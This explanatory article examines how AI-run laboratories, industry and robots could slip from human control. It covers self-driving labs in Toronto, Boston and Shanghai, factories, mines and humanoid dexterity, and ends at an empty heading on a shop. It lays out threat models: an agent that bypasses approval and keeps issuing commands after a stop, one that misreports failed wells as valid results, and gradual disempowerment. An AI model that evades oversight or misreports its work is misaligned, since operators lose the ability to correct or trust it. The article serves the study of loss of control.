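# How autonomous AI running laboratories, industry and other physical processes could escape human control

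## What does losing control of a physical process mean?

An autonomous process is a physical process in which artificial intelligence (AI) chooses the next action and machines carry it out without a person approving each step. Some chemistry laboratories already work this way for hours at a time, and some researchers expect factories, mines and power plants to follow. People control such a process as long as they can see what it is doing, understand it, correct it in time and stop it without consequences they would find unacceptable. They can lose that control in an afternoon, if an AI system acts against its operators and they cannot stop it, or over decades, by handing over one task after another until they can no longer take the tasks back.

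### A laboratory that picks its next measurement

*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes one such process at the University of Toronto. The chemists wanted to know which oxidant, at which strength, best turns a simple starting compound into a dye. They prepared a plate of 28 small wells containing six oxidants at four strengths each, plus four controls. An instrument drew a sample from one well at a time, separated the mixture and weighed its molecules. An AI system running on the language model Claude Opus 5 picked a well, read the result and picked the next one. It submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results during a period of 8 hours and 27 minutes in which no researcher sent it a message.

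A sensor turns something in the world into data, as the Toronto instrument's detectors do. An actuator turns a command into a change in the world, as the instrument's pumps and sampling needle do. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) groups both under operational technology, meaning programmable equipment that detects or causes direct changes in its physical surroundings. When sensors and actuators are connected so that a system acts, measures the result and uses the measurement to choose its next action, they form a closed loop. A thermostat chooses its actions by a fixed rule, whereas the Toronto system used an AI agent, which is software that perceives its surroundings and picks actions to raise its chance of reaching a goal. Ross King, who built some of the first robot scientists, repeats a similar textbook definition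 in his survey of the field, *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026). He dates the first direct control of laboratory equipment by an AI system to 1990. A laboratory in which software selects the experiments, robots perform them and the results guide the next round is now called a self-driving laboratory. The Toronto laboratory was self-driving for only part of the loop, since the agent prepared no reactions.

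A process can escape its operators' control even if the AI running it falls well short of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do the cognitive work people do at a competitive cost. People dispute that term. OpenAI defines it as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, while Ajeya Cotra, who edits the AI forecasting newsletter *Planned Obsolescence*, wrote in January 2026 that she tries to avoid it because it is so easy to water down. AGI does matter a great deal to whether machines could ever do without people altogether.

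Processes also differ in how many of the decisions a person makes. Under the tightest arrangement, a person approves each action before a machine carries it out, which engineers call a human in the loop. Under a looser one, the person watches and can intervene, but the machine does not wait for approval. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a safety framework for self-driving laboratories, calls this "human-on-the-loop". Some processes involve no person at all. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) uses the term "dark laboratories" for laboratories meant to keep running and handle their own faults without people.

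The Toronto campaign formally had a human on the loop. A researcher approved the goal, the measuring method, the number of measurements and the list of wells once, at the start, and could stop the agent at any time. But midway through the eight and a half hours, a human was still on the loop only if someone was watching, since a supervisor who falls asleep is no longer supervising, even if nothing about the machine has changed. A log of messages is not enough to determine whether anyone was watching.

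Researchers have proposed several scales of autonomy to make such distinctions precise, but the scales do not match. Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions*, place A-Lab, a robotic laboratory for inorganic materials, on the fourth of five levels, where people intervene a little. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026) places the same laboratory at level five, with no human supervision. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), which has its own scale, suggests also reporting the number of mandatory human approvals divided by the number of consequential decisions. For Toronto, suppose that the two mandatory approvals are approving the limits and switching on the agent, and that the decisions are those two plus the campaign's 20 measurements. The ratio is then 2/22, or about 0.09. It would be 1 if a person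 had to approve every measurement. The ratio depends on what is counted as a decision, and an approval counts in full even if the person clicks "approve" without reading.

### The four abilities

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control very broadly, as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Achieving them takes a working loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention. To sense, decide and intervene, an operator must be able to see what the process is doing, understand it, and correct or stop it. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires nearly the same abilities. The people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to monitor it, interpret its output, override it and bring it to a halt in a safe state, though the article sets no limit on what the halt may cost.

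Any one of the four can fail while the other three hold, and the Toronto laboratory, with small changes, is enough to show it.

Two of the 28 wells never gave usable data, and the agent flagged both as possible failures to transfer the sample. Suppose it had instead logged them as reactions that made no dye. The chemists would still have understood how the agent ranked the wells, had plenty of time to change the ranking, and had a working stop button. But they would no longer have known what had happened on the plate, and because the record looked fine, they would have had no reason to intervene.

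People can stop understanding a process even when they can still see all its data. The wells with hypochlorite (the active ingredient of household bleach) had used up nearly all of their starting compound but held far less dye than the wells with potassium permanganate. Anyone who ranked the wells by how much starting compound had been used up would have picked the wrong ones. Liu and colleagues could trust the agent's interpretation because three organic chemists reviewed its identification of the dye, and because a separately made sample of the dye gave the same signals. Without the chemists, or with a reaction too strange for any chemist to judge, people could still watch the run, change its limits and stop it, but they could not tell whether they should.

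Correction nearly failed in the real campaign. About 20 minutes after approving it, the researcher asked the agent to measure every well and raised the limit from 20 measurements to 30. The interface had no way to amend approved limits, so the change was written directly into the campaign record, bypassing the approval step. This worked, but the ability to bypass approval is itself a weakness. Without it, the researcher could have watched, understood and halted the campaign, but not corrected it. Correction depends as much on timing as on access. In simulated reruns, the team allowed 15 minutes per measurement. At that rate, someone who notices a wrong setting in the morning is too late to correct a night's worth of measurements, and if each measurement uses up its sample, those samples are lost.

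The last part of control is the ability to stop the process. The Toronto system has an emergency stop that blocks further submissions until a person releases it. Nobody tried it during the campaign, but pressing it would have done little harm, perhaps losing some samples and a day of work. If the same instrument had to test every batch of a drug before a hospital could use it, and the hospital had no other tester, stopping it would be much harder. The staff could still watch the agent, check its readings and adjust its settings between batches. The emergency stop would still work, but nobody would press it because patients would then go without the drug.

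The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines a loss-of-control scenario as one in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its whole scheme for emergencies on the distinction between costly and impossible. Whether a machine can be stopped depends on the machine itself, but whether stopping it is too costly depends largely on what people have come to need from it.

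Delegation is not in itself a loss of control. Chin and colleagues insist on asking who is in control, and at what level. The Toronto researchers gave up control over the order of the measurements but kept control of the campaign, roughly as a manager does with a competent assistant. Who is in control is the more serious question, because a plant's operators may have all four abilities over a process that the town downstream cannot influence at all.

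### Acute and gradual loss

In an acute loss of control, an AI system suddenly acts against its operators and they cannot stop it. In Toronto, this would have happened if an agent had got past the approval step, sent its own commands to the instrument and kept sending them after someone pressed stop. Loss of control is gradual when people keep handing over tasks and decisions until they can no longer take them back.

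Early work on AI safety was mostly about the first kind. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) calls this a threshold view, in which a sufficiently capable system either remains under human control or does not, and contrasts it with newer work on chronic and partial forms. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) distinguishes losses by cause. In active loss, AI systems circumvent or oppose oversight, while in passive loss, people delegate important decisions because competition pushes them to or because they trust the machine. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) treats speed and cause separately, which seems right, since a system could undermine its operators slowly.

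The slow kind of loss could happen in the same laboratory even if the agent always followed its instructions. In the first year, a chemist checks every spectrum the agent reads. The agent is nearly always right, so in the second year she checks one in ten. Rival groups that check none publish faster. By the fifth year, the department no longer teaches students to read spectra by hand, and the instrument's maker has dropped the manual controls. In the tenth year, someone doubts a result, and nobody in the building can check it.

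Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make this argument about whole societies. Firms that keep strict human oversight lose ground to firms that do not. Once people expect machines to take over a skill, they have less reason to train anyone in it, and that brings the takeover closer. Economies and states, on this account, have served people fairly well partly because they needed people's work, and the need goes when machines do the work. Since no step requires a machine that seeks power or disobeys, making each AI system faithful to its designers' intentions would not be sufficient. (Andrew Critch's term for a physical version of this is industrial dehumanization: the automation of enough industries to sustain an economy that neither employs nor serves people.)

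Kulveit and colleagues argue that people may notice they are losing control and still fail to stop it, because companies that gain from replacing people can spend the gains on influencing law and public opinion. This argument is based on incentives, and nobody has yet observed the full sequence. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) grades scenarios by how severe the harm is and how hard it is to interrupt, but leaves out human disempowerment as too uncertain for its method. Evidence for acute loss of control is also limited. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found early signs of the relevant capabilities in AI systems, though not at levels that would enable loss of control, and reported that experts disagree widely about how likely such a loss is.

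### What a physical process adds

Engineers have their own uses for the phrase "loss of control." Stix and colleagues collected examples including an aircraft leaving its intended flight path, a car veering away from where the driver steers it, the runaway chain reaction at Chernobyl, and a mislaid radioactive source. In most of these cases, people lose control without anything else gaining it. Chin and colleagues argue that AI can likewise make people lose control through disruption alone, without gaining any itself.

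King observes that a wrong sentence from a chatbot is a nuisance, whereas a wrong command to a laboratory can break equipment, waste scarce material or put someone in danger. A robot can also receive the right command and still drop the vial. Wu and colleagues, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California and the University of Nottingham, list misaligned robots, spills, unintended motion and damage to the laboratory, and one fault sometimes sets off others. Their remedy is to have a person steer the robot arm from a distance with a hand controller. In one fault they staged, the operator had to tilt the arm, pick up a fallen vial and put it back in its holder.

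Switching off the software that runs a chemical plant also does not remove the chemicals. Engineers cannot restore a reacted mixture or a mined hillside the way they can restore a database from yesterday's copy. Physical processes need space and resources too. Cotra's list of what AI systems would need to go on multiplying without people includes mines for high-purity quartz, wafer and chip production, giant buildings and new power sources. All of these would use land, energy and materials that people may want for something else, and Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI systems could outbid people for such resources until even necessities become unaffordable. This concern applies to large-scale operations, not to a dye-testing laboratory.

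Some features of physical processes help people keep control. Software can be copied in seconds, but an instrument that takes a quarter of an hour per sample limits how fast an AI agent can work. Robots jam, and for now someone usually has to unjam them. Owners of expensive equipment also tend to be careful with it. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* rejects full autonomy at large shared research facilities as an unacceptable operational risk, because failures cost so much and users' experiments differ so widely. If a process breaks down without people, they can stop it by walking away, although that may be the most dangerous way to stop a chemical plant.

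### Samuel Butler's version

The idea that people could lose control to machines is older than the electronic computer. On 13 June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, published *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius" by Samuel Butler, who later became a novelist. He argued that machines were developing much as animals had, with usefulness to people playing the role of natural selection, and that people were making their own successors. He expected this to happen without a revolt, as more people each day spent their lives tending machines, which would treat them kindly, as people treat horses and dogs. Butler also noted that machines were held back because they could not reproduce without human help. He proposed destroying every machine at once, and wrote that if anyone called this impossible, it proved that the servitude had already begun. Osborne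 notes in *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise* that Butler reused the letter in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* records that Alan Turing cited the novel when he raised the loss of control to machines. Butler thought machines that reproduce without people were a very remote prospect. In January 2026, Cotra judged it more likely than not that AI systems able to go on copying themselves if every human died would arrive within ten years.

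## How much of a laboratory can AI run today?

In the most automated laboratories of 2026, AI systems design experiments and interpret the results, and robots do most of the handling in between. People still choose the goal, prepare the materials, restock the machines and fix them. A system in Boston and another in Shanghai mix their own samples, unlike the Toronto system.

### GPT-5 and the cost of a protein

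OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, connected the language model GPT-5 to Ginkgo's laboratory in Boston, where robots run experiments that users specify through software. OpenAI announced the results on 5 February 2026 in *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis*, and Smith, Wong and colleagues give the details in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*.

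GPT-5 had to lower the cost per gram of making a protein. Biologists usually make proteins by putting DNA into living cells. In cell-free protein synthesis, they instead break the cells open and mix the contents (the lysate) with DNA and a long list of chemicals. The test protein glows green, so a light sensor can measure how much a mixture has made. The best published recipe, from Michael Jewett's laboratory at Stanford University, cost $1,676 per litre of mixture and yielded about 2.4 grams of protein per litre, or $698 per gram.

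GPT-5 designed experiments for plates of 384 tiny wells. Each plate had room for 78 recipes in four copies, plus controls. For each recipe, GPT-5 chose which chemicals to add and how much of each. In the first round it had no examples or data and relied on its training. After that it also had earlier results, and it wrote notebook entries interpreting the data and proposing what to try next.

Before a design reached the robots, a program compared it with a template and rejected plates with the wrong layout, too few copies, unavailable chemicals or volumes that the machines could not dispense. Because some designs failed this check, the team had GPT-5 produce twice as many as they planned to run.

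The template could show that the robots were able to carry out a plate, but not that the plate made sense. GPT-5 once converted units by dividing by a million instead of a thousand, which left the plate's wells with only two sugars, glucose and ribose. The robots ran it, and no well made any protein. On another plate, GPT-5 overrode the required volume of a buffer to make room for more chemicals, and the wells were overfilled. The team then tightened the template. Smith and colleagues found no other fundamental flaws in 480 plates, which is a good record, but they found these two only after the robots had finished. An error that only lowered the yield would have been much harder to spot.

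In the first three rounds, the team also had a second language model, told to act as a senior scientist, critique and rank the designs. The best recipes came from plates with low scores as well as high ones, and costs kept falling in two later rounds that had no ranking. So the experiment gives no clear evidence that the AI reviewer helped.

Once a design had passed, Ginkgo's software turned it into commands for a row of carts, each with one instrument and a robotic arm. The machines dispensed the ingredients, usually kept the plate at 30°C for 20 hours, and measured its glow. The data then went back to GPT-5. Ginkgo's staff had written all the procedures that the instruments followed, and GPT-5 could choose what went into a plate but could not reprogram a machine.

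People did much of the remaining work. The paper's list of contributions includes eight people who loaded and unloaded supplies and did the manual experiments, and six who monitored the laboratory remotely. Others grew bacteria, made lysate from them and prepared the chemical stocks. An outside company produced the DNA in bulk.

People also changed the experiment between rounds. In the first round, copies of the same recipe gave very different yields. GPT-5 pointed this out in its notebook, but Ginkgo's staff had to test the stock solutions by hand, dilute some and reformulate others. Later they bought chemicals that GPT-5 had proposed. After the third round, the team switched to a different DNA template and improved its lysate, and for the fourth it gave GPT-5 a computer, internet access and the Stanford team's paper. Costs then dropped sharply. Because all of this happened at about the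 same time, the study cannot separate GPT-5's contribution from everyone else's.

OpenAI reports six rounds, more than 36,000 recipes, 580 plates and a 40% reduction in cost. Smith and colleagues also give these totals, but they count only 480 plates and 29,527 recipes in the six rounds and do not explain the difference. The winning recipe cost $422 per gram and yielded 3.04 grams per litre, which works out to about $1,283 per litre of mixture. That is 23% less than the Stanford mixture, and the yield was 27% higher, so the cheaper mixture and the higher yield contributed roughly equally to the saving.

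Most of the first part probably had little to do with GPT-5's choice of chemicals. Lysate and DNA account for more than 90% of the cost of the Stanford recipe, and the winning recipe cut lysate from 30% to 25% of the volume and DNA from about 8.7 to 5 nanomolar. The methods section lists these lower amounts as the standard for all reactions unless otherwise noted, which suggests that people set them. The higher yield is easier to credit to GPT-5, though the better lysate may also have helped.

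The 40% figure also comes from reactions that people ran by hand in 2-millilitre tubes. In the 384-well plates that the robots used for the search, the winning recipe yielded only 0.29 grams per litre, against roughly 0.25 for the Stanford recipe. Mixtures in small wells get less oxygen. Another of GPT-5's recipes averaged 0.72 grams per litre in the plates, though results varied a lot between copies, and in tubes it was still 38% cheaper than Stanford's. All of the Stanford figures come from the Stanford paper, so the recipes were not tested side by side in the same laboratory.

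It is also unclear how far the recipes apply to other proteins. The team tried to make twelve others with one of its best recipes. Six appeared in amounts visible on a gel, and a second test detected nine. The limits OpenAI lists include the study's reliance on one protein and one reaction system, and its need for people to improve protocols and handle reagents. Every author works or has worked for one of the two companies that paid for the study. Jewett, whose record the team had beaten, still called the work "a pretty big deal" in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*.

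### AutoDNA writes its own instrument code

Ginkgo's staff kept GPT-5 away from the code that drives the instruments, but at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, AI agents write that code. The laboratory there, AutoDNA, makes, copies and reads DNA using more than 20 instruments linked by robotic arms and pipettes. *Nature* published the work on 4 November 2026. *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a preprint, described an earlier version.

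A user types a request in ordinary language. A planning agent drafts a procedure, with help from an agent that searches the scientific literature and another that tracks the reagents in stock. A coding agent turns the procedure into commands for the instruments. An execution agent schedules the commands, runs them and reports the results to the planner. If the results are poor, a sixth agent suggests what went wrong, and the planner revises the procedure.

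The coding agent can do its job because AutoDNA reduces every instrument to a few simple commands, each described in plain language. A thermal cycler, which heats and cools samples, has one command to set the temperature and one to start. The agent works out these commands from the instrument's technical documents. When the researchers withheld the descriptions, the agent produced only an outline that no machine could run.

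In the simplest trial, a user asked for a test that detects particular genetic sequences, with a reading every five minutes and a threshold for calling a sample positive. Without being asked, the coding agent added a step to close the tubes during heating, which stops the sample evaporating. It also caught a missing transfer in its own code that would have left the instruments heating and measuring empty wells. AutoDNA and a person running the test by hand agreed on which of the eight samples were positive.

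In a harder trial, the agents had to find a good way to build DNA with an enzyme, one letter at a time. Errors accumulate with each letter, so if each addition succeeds 97.7% of the time, only about 83% (0.977⁸) of eight-letter strands come out complete. The user asked for the highest possible yield first and speed second. The agents compared two washing liquids, added a detergent, and then raised the concentrations of a cobalt salt, the enzyme and the DNA building blocks. The success rate per letter rose from 93% to 98%. The agents then shortened the reaction time, but the yield slipped and they stopped.

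AutoDNA's final yield was comparable to one that human experts had published. GPT-5 in Boston had varied the amounts of listed chemicals within a fixed procedure, whereas AutoDNA's agents also decided which parts of the procedure to vary. But they ran only a handful of rounds, on a reaction that other scientists had already worked out how to improve, and one agent's task was to look up such work.

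The agents can share the instruments among several users. In one trial, three people's requests overlapped, and two of the experiments needed the same heater. The coding agent rewrote one experiment to use the thermal cycler, which can also hold a steady temperature. All three finished in 304 minutes, compared with 473 if they had run one after another. EconoTimes' *Shanghai Jiao Tong’s AutoDNA Coordinates Work Across More Than 20 Types* (2026) reports that AutoDNA, in the version published in *Nature*, ran concurrent procedures 3.2 times faster.

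In the longest trial, the system stored a sentence in DNA and read it back. The planning agent devised a code that turned the sentence's 46 characters into 78 short strands. The agents reused the procedure from the earlier trial to build the strands. The machines built and stored the strands, prepared them for sequencing and read them, and the system recovered the sentence exactly. In the preprint, the run took 162.9 hours and used 25 instruments and 9,365 commands, and people only topped up reagents during it. *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世* (Jiang, 2026), a report in the newspaper *China Science Daily*, gives 11,382 operations for the published version and lists cancer detection as a further application alongside genetic testing, DNA synthesis and storage.

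At three and a half hours per character, this method is too slow for practical data storage. But the machines received a command about once a minute for nearly a week, and the sentence survived. A person who had to approve each command would have needed colleagues to take over at night.

Nakamura (2026), in *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか*, notes that people still restock AutoDNA and maintain its instruments, and that it has been shown to run only particular experiments on equipment prepared for them, not to do research in general. The agents check the code, the stock of reagents and whether an instrument is free, but Wu and colleagues describe no step in which an agent or a person checks whether the requested DNA would be safe to make. That hardly matters for strands of eight letters, but the team wants to open the laboratory to more non-specialists. OpenAI acknowledges that its own results may have implications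 for biosecurity.

### Connecting AI to ordinary equipment

Ginkgo and the Shanghai team built their laboratories around automation, but most laboratories have a mixture of instruments from different makers, and getting them to work together can take specialists weeks or months. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wants to cut this to hours or minutes with its Model Hardware Standard, a common format through which AI agents can operate physical devices. It released a research preview on 27 August 2026 (Forlini, 2026, in *Fortune*). *Anthropic wants Claude to run life sciences R&D* (Buntz, 2026) connects the standard to a plan from June, in which Anthropic said it wanted Claude to run scientific workflows as well as help plan them.

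Anthropic describes the standard as a driver, the kind of software that lets a computer communicate with a printer. The driver gives each device simple commands such as "read the temperature" and "set the temperature". It also stores facts that an AI agent could not learn from the device's code, such as the weight of a robot arm. A user can type these facts in or supply them by answering an agent's questions. The driver uses the commands and facts to generate a file listing what the device can measure, what an agent may adjust and which safety limits apply. The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* gives the example of limits on a robot arm's speed and angles.

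An AI agent can write a script for a task instead of deciding on every movement itself. In one trial, Claude repeatedly adjusted a laser and checked through a camera where the beam had gone, until it understood the setup. It then wrote a script that aligned the laser with a single command. The script is faster and more predictable, but while it runs, there may be no person or AI considering each step. Safety then depends heavily on whether someone entered the right limits in the driver.

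Anthropic's partners report useful results from AI agents in laboratories. At Carnegie Mellon University, an agent ran dose-response experiments about three times faster than before, using instruments attached to three computers with incompatible interfaces. At QuEra, a company that builds quantum computers, an agent developed a controller that restores a laser to its exact frequency 99.3% of the time without human help. Anthropic chose to publicise these trials, and it gives no failure rate for most of them.

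It does describe one failure, at the biotechnology company Genentech. Protein samples foamed and caused errors, which Claude treated as software bugs. Researchers had to guide it to see that the problem was in the liquid. Anthropic says that Claude's grasp of space and physical objects is limited because it learns about them through text and images, and that experts still need to supervise it. The standard also doesn't work with equipment that has no programming interface. Anthropic plans to develop further safety tests with its partners during the preview and to make the standard open source afterwards.

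### Who checks the results?

Ross King's robot scientist Adam, whose findings were published in 2009, was the first machine to form hypotheses about what particular genes do in yeast metabolism and then test them itself. According to *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories*, a history and roadmap of the field, later experiments done by hand confirmed Adam's conclusions.

In 2023, the team behind A-Lab, a robotic materials laboratory in Berkeley, reported in *Nature* that the laboratory had autonomously made dozens of new materials within days. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* recounts that outside researchers then questioned the claimed materials and that the paper later needed a correction. A-Lab now has an AI agent that interprets results and proposes the next experiments, so if the agent misreads a result, the error could affect what the laboratory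 makes next.

The Boston team's results were easier to check. The team knew which protein it was making, every plate included known amounts of that protein for comparison, and only the best recipes mattered, so people could remake a small selection in tubes and ignore tens of thousands of others. But if a laboratory claims dozens of discoveries, someone has to check each one, which may require an expert who can tell a new material from a familiar one. Faster robots make this harder unless checking speeds up too.

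The table below compares the division of labour in Boston, in Shanghai and in the trials of Anthropic's standard.

| Task | GPT-5 and Ginkgo | AutoDNA | Model Hardware Standard trials |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Setting the goal | OpenAI and Ginkgo researchers | The user, in a typed request | Researchers at each partner |
| Designing experiments | GPT-5, within a template and a list of chemicals that people set | AI agents, using published work | Researchers, with agents adjusting settings during a run |
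| Executing them | Robots, using procedures that staff wrote; people ran the tube tests | Robots, using code that agents wrote | Instruments, using an agent's commands or scripts |
| Interpreting results | GPT-5, with some checks by people | AI agents | Agents and researchers |
| Checking safety | A program checks that each plate is feasible; staff monitor remotely | Agents check code, stock and instrument status | The driver applies limits for each device; experts supervise |
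| Maintaining the equipment | Staff load supplies and support the software | People restock and repair | People, though agents recover from some faults |

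## How much of industry can AI run today?

Most machines in a modern factory run on fixed automation, repeating motions that an engineer worked out beforehand. A welding robot on a car line moves its arm along the same path for every car. If a panel arrives five centimetres out of place, the robot welds the wrong spot or stops. In the laboratories in Boston and Shanghai, by contrast, AI chose the next action in situations that nobody had programmed it to handle.

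Damon Binder notes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century. But they couldn't see or think, so engineers had to program every motion in advance, which was very expensive. A car maker can spread that cost over hundreds of thousands of identical welds, but a workshop that makes only forty of an item usually can't, so people still do the work there.

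### Factories with the lights off

A "lights-out" factory has so few people on the floor that it can run in the dark. The Japanese company FANUC, whose robots help to build more robots, was running parts of its factories unattended for weeks at a time two decades before ChatGPT came out. These factories can run unattended because engineers have made the work predictable. Identical parts arrive in known positions, and if a sensor detects a fault, the machine stops and waits for a person. An unattended factory may therefore use very little AI.

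Highly automated factories usually still have people on site. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate in the magazine *Asterisk*, Ajeya Cotra mentions almost fully automated factories where a person still picks things up and puts them down. Her opponent, the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee, suspects that chip factories have already automated most of their routine tasks and keep people on the night shift because machines sometimes need fixing, though he says he doesn't know the industry well.

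### Trucks, taxis and cooling systems

Mining companies removed the drivers from some haul trucks by making the mine more like a factory. At Rio Tinto's iron-ore mines in Western Australia, driverless trucks carry ore along private roads the company has mapped, and software assigns each truck a place to load and a place to dump. The trucks can brake for obstacles, but they rarely have to predict what a pedestrian will do, because the mine keeps pedestrians away. Staff supervise from a control centre in Perth, more than a thousand kilometres away, but someone at the mine has to repair any truck that breaks down.

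Driverless taxis share the road with everyone else, so their AI has much more to decide. A Waymo taxi chooses for itself when to pull out around a parked van or give way to a cyclist. Remote staff can advise a car that gets stuck, and depot workers clean, charge and repair the fleet. Lee recalls that ten years ago Waymo's software already handled 99% of cases correctly, and people thought they could extrapolate to 99.99%. That meant cutting failures from one case in a hundred to one in ten thousand, and it proved very hard to predict how long this would take. Lee thinks Waymo's technology now works, but he expects it to take years before most taxis are driverless, because someone has to build the factories and win regulators' approval.

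A robot that works can also spread slowly for more mundane reasons. Six years before the debate, Lee visited George Mason University in Virginia, where a company called Starship was running wheeled robots that delivered lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since, but its robots are not everywhere. Lee isn't sure exactly why, though he suspects that they need too much maintenance for a business with thin margins.

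Chemical plants and power stations used closed-loop controllers, which adjust valves by a fixed formula, long before AI. A few companies have let a machine-learning system choose some of the settings instead. In 2018 Google let one control the cooling in some of its data centres, within limits set by engineers, and operators could switch back to the ordinary controls. In 2022 the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR had AI run part of a chemical plant for five weeks, including valves that operators had previously adjusted by hand. Neither system could do physical repairs, such as mending a leaking pipe.

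### Humanoid robots

Car factories can arrange everything around their robots, but kitchens, building sites and most warehouses are set up for people. Companies such as Tesla and Figure are building humanoid robots to work in these places without changing the layout.

Humanoid robots are no longer rare or especially expensive. Cotra thinks manufacturers are producing thousands or tens of thousands of them, though she agrees that they are not very useful yet. Binder reports that the Chinese company Unitree sells its child-sized G1 for around $13,500, and that Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for its full-size Optimus. But Scientific American reports that most humanoids are still in training, either in a simulator or with a person operating them remotely. Binder gives folding laundry and assembling cardboard boxes as examples of what robots can now do with ordinary cameras and simple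 grippers. These skills are useful, but they fall far short of the full range of tasks a warehouse worker does in a day.

The purchase price matters less than how long the robot lasts. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot could pay for itself in six weeks, or about 1,000 hours, if it worked around the clock in place of a person who costs $30 an hour. Lee imagines a robot that has to go back to the factory after a week because its elbow motor has worn out. By then it would have done at most 168 hours of work, worth about $5,000, and its owner would have to pay for the repair. Neither Binder nor Lee says how long current humanoids run between failures, which they would need to know to settle this.

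Lee also doubts that a humanoid is the right machine for most jobs. A simpler robot that is cheaper, sturdier and easier to repair can usually do 90% of the task. The factory then needs a person only to put the box of parts next to the robot, so the robot doesn't need legs.

### Can a robot learn dexterity without touch?

Rodney Brooks argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that today's humanoid robots will not become good with their hands, however much their makers spend on training. Brooks has built robots for decades, including the Roomba vacuum cleaner. He also has a commercial interest in the question, because his current company makes wheeled robots for warehouses.

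He is objecting to training robots by having them imitate people. Tesla trains Optimus on recordings of workers who wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they fold T-shirts and pick things up. Figure also plans to train its robots on first-person video. Other groups have a person steer a robot through a task lasting 10 to 30 seconds, hundreds of times, until a neural network can imitate it. Benjie Holson, a colleague of Brooks, guesses from published videos that robots trained this way are accurate to within one to three centimetres, which is enough for folding a towel but not for threading a needle.

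The companies hope that robots will learn to use their hands from enough footage, as language models learned from enough text. Brooks thinks they misunderstand why the earlier systems worked. Speech recognition systems learn from sound that engineers have cut into short frames and split into frequency bands. These techniques come partly from telephone engineers, who had already worked out what a listener needs to hear. Image recognition systems have a structure that imitates cells in the visual cortex of cats and monkeys. Language models learn from writing, which people invented to carry language across distance and time. In all these cases, people had already found a way to record what mattered. But nobody has found a good way to record, store and play back what a fingertip feels, so a video of someone tying a knot leaves out much of the information that the person used.

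The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Brooks describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, her fingertips are anaesthetised. She repeatedly fails to pick up a match, fumbles to turn it the right way round, and takes four times as long.

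She did eventually light the match, and a robot that needed half a minute per match might still be worth having if it were cheap enough. But unlike a robot trained only on video, she could still feel forces in her muscles and the rest of her hand, and she had a lifetime of practice with working fingertips.

Brooks also suspects that robots are learning the wrong thing. The usual training method teaches a robot which movement to make for each set of sensor readings. People seem to follow a plan, such as "get hold of the match, turn it, strike it", and use touch to adjust the plan as they go. If he is right, robots will need different training as well as better sensors.

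Clara Collier, who moderated the debate between Cotra and Lee, relays a common reply. A driverless car's cameras can't do everything a human eye does, but engineers can add radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. A robot hand might similarly combine pressure and infrared sensors. This is a good reason to think robots need not copy human skin, but the new sensors would still need training data, and nobody has years of recordings from them either.

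Some researchers are starting to collect such data. Pulkit Agrawal's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology fixed a robot hand to a glove, about ten centimetres from the wearer's hand. The wearer moves the robot's fingers by moving their own and feels some of the forces on the robot hand's joints, while touch sensors on the robot hand record the contact. Brooks considers this an improvement on video but still far from capturing human touch.

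Binder replies that crude hands can do a great deal under good control. Amputees have farmed and welded with split hooks, which are two rigid fingers worked by a cable. People have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and surgeons now operate through robots. In each case a person's skill controls a mechanical hand, so a sufficiently capable AI could in principle do the same work with the same hand. Cotra likewise leans towards the view that humanoids have been held back more by their "brains" than by their bodies. However, the hook is weaker evidence than it looks, because the wearer feels the cable pull against the shoulder and so still has some sense of force.

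Language models seem to make robots easier to use. In August 2025, Anthropic had two teams of employees with no robotics expertise try to get a robot dog to perform tasks (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026, *Project Fetch*). The team that could ask Claude for help got more done, and faster, than the team that had only the internet. But programming a robot dog is mostly mental work, so the result has little bearing on Brooks's argument about hands.

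Perhaps the best answer to Brooks is to redesign jobs to suit simpler machines. Binder points out that a robot doesn't need fingers to squeeze a drill's trigger if the drill is part of its arm. Brooks himself notes that as warehouses adopted robots with suction cups, shippers adopted soft packages that the cups can grab easily. His argument is therefore strong against a humanoid that can step into any manual job, but much weaker against factories that redesign their jobs. Brooks forecasts that even minimally dexterous humanoids will take more than ten years to become profitable. Scientific American contrasts this with the forecast of Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, who said in March 2025 that the problem was "a few-years-away".

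### A language model runs a shop

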